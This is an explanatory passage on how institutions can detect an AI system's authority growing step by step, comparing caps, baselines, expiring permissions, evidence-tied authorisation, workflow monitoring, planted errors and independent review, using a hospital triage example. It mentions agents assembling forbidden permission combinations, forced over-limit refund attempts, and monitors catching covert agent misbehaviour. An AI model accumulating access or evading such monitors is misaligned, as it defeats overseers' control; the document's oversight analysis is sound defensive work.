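The baseline record takes a few days to make at the start and may be impossible to make three years later. It should cover more than the system's share of the work, such as how long a nurse spends on each case and how many nurses can run the desk alone. Even a good record won't reveal the loss of a safeguard the hospital added after making it, which is why the FDA recommends testing AI devices against both the original and the latest version. The evidence for this design comes mostly from simulations of medical software, and it shows that a fixed baseline can catch a slow decline in accuracy. It doesn't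 show how well a baseline works when an institution is handing over decisions.

### Setting a cap

A cap compares the system's whole authority with a fixed level, so it needs no record of the past. A cap of 50 percent also stops the hospital's fourth request. A cap and a limit on the total rise can give different results when the system doesn't start from zero. If older software had already settled 20 percent of cases, the third request would bring the share to 65 percent, and the cap would stop it. A limit of 50 points on the rise would not stop the requests until the fourth.

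A percentage can't reveal permissions that are dangerous only together, such as editing a patient's notes and sending her home because of what they say. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes a ceiling on combinations of permissions. It would stop an AI agent from doing all three of these in one session: reading untrusted content, seeing sensitive data, and changing things or sending them outside. The ceiling counts every permission the agent has held since the session began, including lapsed ones, so the agent can't assemble the forbidden set piece by piece. It also blocks some legitimate work, such as moving private code to a public project. The paper illustrates the idea with a short simulation but doesn't test it.

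Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, measured how much a cap reduces exposure, using 600 invented office tasks and 15 kinds of permission. Limiting each agent to what its department might ever need cut risk-weighted exposure by 27.9 percent compared with granting everything. The cap left most of the exposure in place because it had to be wide enough for every task in the department. Adding a model that predicted what each task needed raised the reduction to 84.4 percent, but the model withheld a necessary permission in 21 percent of the test tasks, above Noyan's 10 percent limit for practical use.

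### Letting permissions expire

Noyan's permissions last for one task. A committee can also make permissions temporary, over a longer period, by giving each approval an end date, after which the permission lapses unless somebody renews it. Whoever considers the renewal compares the permission with current needs.

Suppose each of the hospital's approvals lasts a year. If the committee never renews any, the first extension ends as the third begins, and the system's share never rises above 30 percent. If the committee renews each one on its merits, the share still reaches 90 percent. Neither case raises an alarm, because nobody adds up the permissions in force. The committee also has to make 12 decisions in three years instead of six.

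Expiry is better at removing permissions that have outlived their purpose. In the CreepScope simulations, privilege creep fell to zero when each permission lasted for a single step. Without expiry, somebody has to remember to revoke permissions, and Rathee, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) observe in *Pincer* that users rarely revoke those they granted under a deadline. They propose a separate AI model that learns from the user's past decisions and authorises access to files and other resources for one task at a time. It outperformed several other methods on synthetic data. However, if the user has been approving too much, the model may learn to do the same.

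Parkinson and colleagues propose letting an agent hold extra permissions for minutes at a time. If the agent kept needing the same permission, their system would suggest that the owner make it permanent. They warn that these additions can each be reasonable but together give the agent far more access than it needs.

### Justifying everything from nothing

In a review of the whole set of permissions, the institution imagines that the system has none and asks which ones it would grant today. If the hospital does this every year and applies its limit of 50 percent, it finds a share of 30 percent at the end of the first year and 60 percent at the end of the second. It therefore discovers that the share is over the limit six months after the fourth extension took effect. If it holds the review every 18 months instead, just before any extension due that day, the share is 45 percent at the first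 review and 90 percent at the second.

This review can reveal dangerous combinations and reasons that no longer hold, which a percentage would not show. It also takes more effort than the designs described so far, because reviewers have to understand all the work at once.

Many companies run something similar, called access recertification, in which managers periodically confirm that each employee still needs each account. Published evidence on whether it works is thin. In a 2014 study, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov interviewed people who do these reviews and heard about problems with scale, technical complexity and human error. They then tested a new review screen with 340 participants. It made most of the tasks faster but barely improved accuracy. Excess access is common. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts on cloud services used only 1 percent of their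 permissions, though it doesn't show how many of those companies ran reviews.

Government budgeting offers a discouraging precedent. In the early 1960s the US Department of Agriculture justified its whole budget from zero. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and a colleague found that this took a lot of work and changed very little. Officials mostly couldn't reconsider programmes that the law required or that nobody intended to end. A hospital that had already closed its night triage desk would have the same problem when reviewing its AI system's authority.

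| Design at the hospital | When the alarm comes | System's share at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline from the first day | Fourth request | 45% |
| Baseline from after the second approval | Sixth request | 75% |
| Cap of 50 percent | Fourth request | 45% |
| One-year permissions, each renewed separately | Never | Reaches 90% |
| One-year permissions, none renewed | Never | Stays at 30% or less |
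| Review of the whole set every year | End of year two | 60% |
| Review of the whole set every 18 months | End of year three | 90% |

### Authorisations that lapse with their evidence

A fixed expiry date is a crude way to decide when a permission should end, because an update could invalidate last month's tests, and a two-year-old test may still be good if what it tested hasn't changed. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a framework published in November, ties each authorisation to the evidence behind it.

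Under R-BED, an institution keeps a register of its evidence. Each entry records the exact configuration tested, the date, the owner, the uncertainty and the components that the result depends on, such as the model, its permissions or the workflow around it. When a component changes, the default effect depends on the size of the change and how much the evidence relies on that component:

| Size of the change | If the component is critical to the evidence | If it is relevant | If it is peripheral |
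|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A person confirms that the evidence still holds | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |
| Minor | Somebody must rerun the test | A person confirms that the evidence still holds | Nothing happens |
| Major | The evidence becomes invalid | Somebody must rerun the test | A person confirms that the evidence still holds |

If the evidence for a claim becomes invalid, the claim reverts to "unresolved", which R-BED does not treat as safe. An authorisation can't outlast the evidence it depends on. Evidence awaiting a retest may support the existing authorisation until a deadline, but it can't support an expansion.

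Srivastava illustrates the method with an invented agent that issues refunds. None of 25 attempts to force an over-limit refund succeeds, but the true success rate could still be as high as 13.7 percent. That is above the 10 percent limit set before the test, so the claim stays unresolved. After the company adds an independent check and runs 60 attempts, none of which succeeds, the upper bound falls to 6.0 percent and the claim passes. The agent still gets only a 30-day pilot on 5 percent of customer requests, because nobody has evidence from real use that it never completes an unauthorised refund.

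If the hospital had recorded that its evidence on nurses' sign-off depended on their workload, a large increase in patients would have forced a retest before the committee could rely on sign-off for another extension. But R-BED wouldn't have added up the six extensions unless the hospital had also entered a claim about the total, such as "nurses settle at least half of all cases".

As Srivastava acknowledges, R-BED also doesn't model the accumulation of many small patches. Under the default table, forty patches to a component that is relevant but not critical would have no effect on the evidence. Srivastava advises institutions to set their own limit on cumulative change. An expiry date also helps, because the next test has to cover the system as it is at that point. R-BED is only a design so far, and nobody has tested any of Srivastava's seven hypotheses about its benefits.

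*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) applies a similar idea while the agent is working. The owner sets a limit on the agent's authority, and within that limit the authority shrinks when the evidence supporting it no longer fits the circumstances. A trading agent tested in calm markets could lose its right to trade alone when prices become volatile, even though the agent itself has not changed. Shajari tested this only in controlled trading scenarios with a simulated broker.

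### Separate evidence for each kind of decision

The hospital's committee also let success with one group of patients count in favour of the next. Jarmak's August 2026 review of how to run coding agents proposed preventing this by giving each class of action its own ladder of autonomy, with no evidence carried over from one class to another. Hundreds of successful service restarts are not evidence that an agent can safely replace the passwords that other programs rely on.

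The evidence for each class comes from a transfer-of-control record. For each action the agent proposes, the record lists the proposal, the level of autonomy then in force, the reviewer's decision and any changes, the outcome, and any later reversal or incident. It has to include proposals that people rejected or let time out, since leaving them out would make the agent look better than it is. The reviewer's changes matter too, because if a reviewer approves every database query only after fixing its date range, the approval rate is 100 percent even though the agent would get the dates wrong if it worked alone.

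A high approval rate is weaker evidence when the sample is small. If 90 percent of approvals are unmodified, the 95 percent interval runs from about 56 to nearly 100 percent with ten cases, and from 82 to 95 percent with a hundred. Jarmak therefore wants the institution to decide beforehand what increase in failures would make more autonomy unacceptable, and to collect enough cases to detect it. If serious failures are too rare for that, the agent's local record can't justify more autonomy, even if it shows no failures. The institution also has to reconsider the agent's autonomy when the model version changes.

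These requirements greatly improve the test for each step, but six classes of patients could each pass it and still add up to 90 percent of cases. Only the proposal's permanent floor, a set of irreversible or far-reaching actions that always need human approval, limits the total. If the hospital had put abdominal pain, children and chest pain on that list, the system could have settled at most 45 percent of cases alone.

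Jarmak calls the support for these practices thin. The ladder is based on one practitioner's article and one controlled study. The article suggests promoting an agent when about 95 percent of approvals involve no changes, but it doesn't measure whether that works. The study found that even as agents improved, people's limited understanding of what the agents were doing made them less willing to automate more.

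### Recomputing the total from raw records

The designs so far start from permissions, so they can miss authority that shifts without a change in permissions. If nurses stop reading what they approve, the system's real share of the decisions rises while its permissions stay the same. Monitoring whole workflows can detect this by using the raw records of each case to work out who decided it. This monitoring compares the complete sequence of steps with the rule for the whole sequence, and finding a compositional policy violation requires the same comparison.

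An experiment by Kale and colleagues, which Jarmak summarises, is the main evidence that monitoring can direct scarce attention well. About 15 percent more covert misbehaviour by AI agents was caught when automated monitors chose which cases people examined than when people spread their attention over everything. The comparison allowed false alarms on one harmless case in a hundred. At that rate, a million harmless actions produce 10,000 false alarms, which people must be paid to investigate.

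The monitors can also fail without anybody noticing. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a healthcare platform that a woman without software training built and ran with AI agents. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running and reported no failure. One report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result. If 76 of 100 scheduled checks pass, four fail and 20 never start, such a report shows a pass rate of 95 percent instead of 76.

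The operator learned to test her checks by recreating the failures they were meant to catch. An institution that recomputes its totals could do the same by altering a copy of its records so that the total exceeds the limit. Ferris and Bonilla describe one operator and one platform, so their study shows that these faults happen but not how often.

### Planting errors to see who is checking

To find out whether its nurses still check the system's recommendations, the hospital can insert a few wrong ones, count how many the nurses reject, and intercept the rest before they affect a patient. This compares the nurses' current performance with a minimum the hospital has set. Airports have long tested their baggage screeners this way, with software that adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images.

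The number of planted errors affects the result. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues found that people searching images missed 7 percent of targets when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one in a hundred did. A hospital that plants many errors will overestimate how alert its nurses are on ordinary days, though it may also make them more alert. A hospital that plants few will take longer to learn how often its nurses miss errors. By the arithmetic in R-BED, nurses who catch all of 29 planted errors could still be missing up to 10 percent, and they would have to catch 299 without a miss to bring that upper limit below 1 percent.

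R-BED also counts how often reviewers reject good recommendations, because a reviewer who blocked everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The hospital should also check that rejections take effect. When Jarmak audited an approval queue in their own system, they found that missing components let scripts run without waiting for a person.

Planted errors don't measure how large the system's role has become. They also take nurses' time, and one that slipped through could hurt a patient.

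### Working without the system

In a scheduled exercise, staff work without the system, and the institution compares what they can do with what they could do before. The hospital might turn the system off for a night of triage and measure waiting times and missed emergencies. Of the eight designs, only this one directly tests whether the hospital could still refuse the next extension. R-BED's drills test whether a warning leads to action in time, not whether people could do the work themselves.

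Evidence from aviation suggests that reviews should test mental skills as well as manual ones. In 2014, Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and turned off much of the automation. The pilots could still fly by hand fairly well, but many had trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position and recognising instrument failures. A nurse may likewise remember how to take a pulse but be slow to work out which of twelve patients should be seen first.

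If the system is better than the nurses, patients may get worse care during an exercise without it. One way to avoid this is to run the system in the background while nurses sort patients without seeing its advice, and have a senior doctor compare their decisions with the system's. But that won't show whether the front desk and the X-ray department can cope without the system. A single successful night, with weeks of notice and extra staff, doesn't show much about a sudden outage either.

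### A reviewer who approved none of the steps

Committee members who approved five extensions have a motive to believe that all five were sound. An independent reviewer can make any of the comparisons above without defending an earlier decision. R-BED grades evidence by how independent its producer is, from the team that runs the system up to an outside party with no commercial stake in the outcome.

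The best evidence that independence matters comes from pollution audits. Duflo and colleagues ran an experiment, published in 2013, in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. Independence wasn't the only cause, because the treatment also included the rechecks and, later, bonuses for accuracy.

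OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes outside assessors from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire who evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, under rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. Such assessors can review the total authority given to an AI system only if their task includes it. Even an honest outsider who sees only the latest request and the state before it will judge just that step.

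### OpenAI's reviews between stages

OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by its staff, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. Such a review can examine everything the model can do at that point, so it may be broader than a comparison with the previous version. But the trigger for the review is a step, the model's move to a new stage.

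A model's authority can grow a lot within a stage. Staff could spend a year giving an internal model more research to do and checking less of its work without the model ever changing stage. The reviews also assess models one at a time, while permissions tend to pass from a model to its successor. Five models in a row could pass their reviews while the company handed over most of its code review. To catch that, reviewers would have to measure the share of the company's decisions that models already make and compare it with an earlier year's share or a limit.

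OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff use of a model built for long tasks revealed failures that evaluations before deployment had missed. The company paused access and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. That would prompt reviews during the research stage, but the documentation would also have to cover the company's growing reliance on models to detect the total.

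### How the designs fail

Renewals can become as automatic as the approvals they were meant to correct. A manager who has to renew 200 permissions by Friday will probably renew them all. A form that makes her think can help. Jarmak cites a 199-person experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which steps that forced participants to think for themselves reduced their reliance on wrong AI advice. Participants liked the most effective versions least, so an institution that chose its forms by popularity would drop those versions. Institutions may do better to require fewer renewals and make each one depend on new evidence.

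Caps tend to rise. By the hospital's fourth request, its system has a good record and a cap that was set before anyone had seen the system work, so it is reasonable to raise the cap to 60, and a little later to 75. A cap that moves whenever a request reaches it has become a step test. The US Congress has raised, extended or redefined the federal debt limit more than 75 times since 1960, usually because the alternative at the time was worse. An institution can slow this down by giving the decision to a different body and requiring it to compare the new cap with the original one rather than the current one.

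People can also disagree about what to measure. Suppose the hospital counts each chest-pain decision ten times, because mistakes there can kill. The system's share is then 32 percent after five extensions and jumps to 96 percent with the sixth. A simple count would stop the fourth request, while the weighted count would stop nothing until the sixth. Both measures are defensible, and a manager who wants the extension will prefer whichever one allows it. The hospital could use both and treat a breach of either limit as an alarm, provided it chooses the measures before it knows the next request.

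Strict review can also drive people to tools that nobody reviews. In a 2024 survey by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 78 percent of people who used AI at work said they brought their own tools. The survey doesn't show that strict rules were the cause, but people would have a reason to bring their own if the official system withheld a needed permission in a fifth of tasks, as Noyan's did. If nurses paste patients' notes into a chatbot on their phones, the hospital's records could show a share of 45 percent when the true share is higher. Quick approval for small, reversible uses would remove some of the temptation, and so would letting staff admit without punishment that they use other tools.

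### When step review and monitoring are enough

Given these weaknesses, an institution might prefer to review each step carefully, watch the results and reverse whatever goes wrong. Patients care whether they get the right treatment, not what percentage of decisions a machine makes. A limit set on the first day may be out of date, and enforcing it could deprive people of a better service. Reviews of the total also take time that nurses and managers could spend on other work.

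This argument is right for many uses. If a coding agent's permission to run tests causes trouble, the programmer will soon notice and can delete the rule in seconds. The insurer's first extension, to windscreen claims, was similar as long as its examiners still had time to handle those claims themselves. Step review is generally enough when mistakes show up quickly, are easy to repair and leave the old way of working intact.

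The hospital partly meets the first condition and gradually stops meeting the last, since good results for patients can hide the nurses' fading skills. It could also monitor the nurses' ability and add up the system's share from the raw records. But once somebody compares those figures with a limit or the first day's figures, the monitoring includes a cumulative test. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what counts as good monitoring.

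### Designs that cover each other's gaps

No single design covers everything, and the evidence for most of them comes from other fields or from simulations.

| Design | Best at finding | Blind to | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | Slow growth | Loss of safeguards added later | Simulations of medical software |
| Cap | Growth past a known limit | Growth below the limit | One test on invented office tasks |
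| Expiry | Permissions nobody needs | The total of renewed permissions | Simulations |
| Review of the whole set | Combinations and outdated reasons | Growth between reviews | Discouraging results in budgeting |
| Workflow monitoring | Shifts that nobody approved | Whatever the records omit | One experiment and one case study |
| Planted errors | Reviewers who have stopped checking | The size of the system's role | Long use in airports |
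| Exercises without the system | Lost ability to refuse | Whether the total is justified | A small study of pilots |
| Independent reviewer | Mistakes that approvers would rather not see | Anything outside the assignment | A field experiment on pollution audits |

For a coding agent, expiring permissions and a ceiling on combinations go well together. Expiry removes old access, and the ceiling blocks dangerous combinations that build up before anything expires. Software can enforce both without a meeting. Monitoring the raw logs would then cover actions that are each permitted but add up to something the user would have refused.

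A hospital has more to lose and needs people to do some of the work. It could combine a cap on the system's total authority with a record of what the system was allowed to do on the first day, so that a review starts in time and reviewers can tell how far that authority has grown. Planting errors in the system's output would show whether nurses still catch mistakes before signing off, and working without the system a few nights a year would show whether they could take over. Reviewers who had approved none of the extensions could examine all of them together once a year, and whenever a request reached the cap.

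At the fourth request, those reviewers would have better evidence than a run of good results. If the nurses had caught most of the planted errors and coped well on the nights they worked alone, raising the cap to 60 might be sensible. If they had caught three in ten and the waiting room had backed up into the corridor, the cap should stay at 45 until the hospital had fixed both problems.
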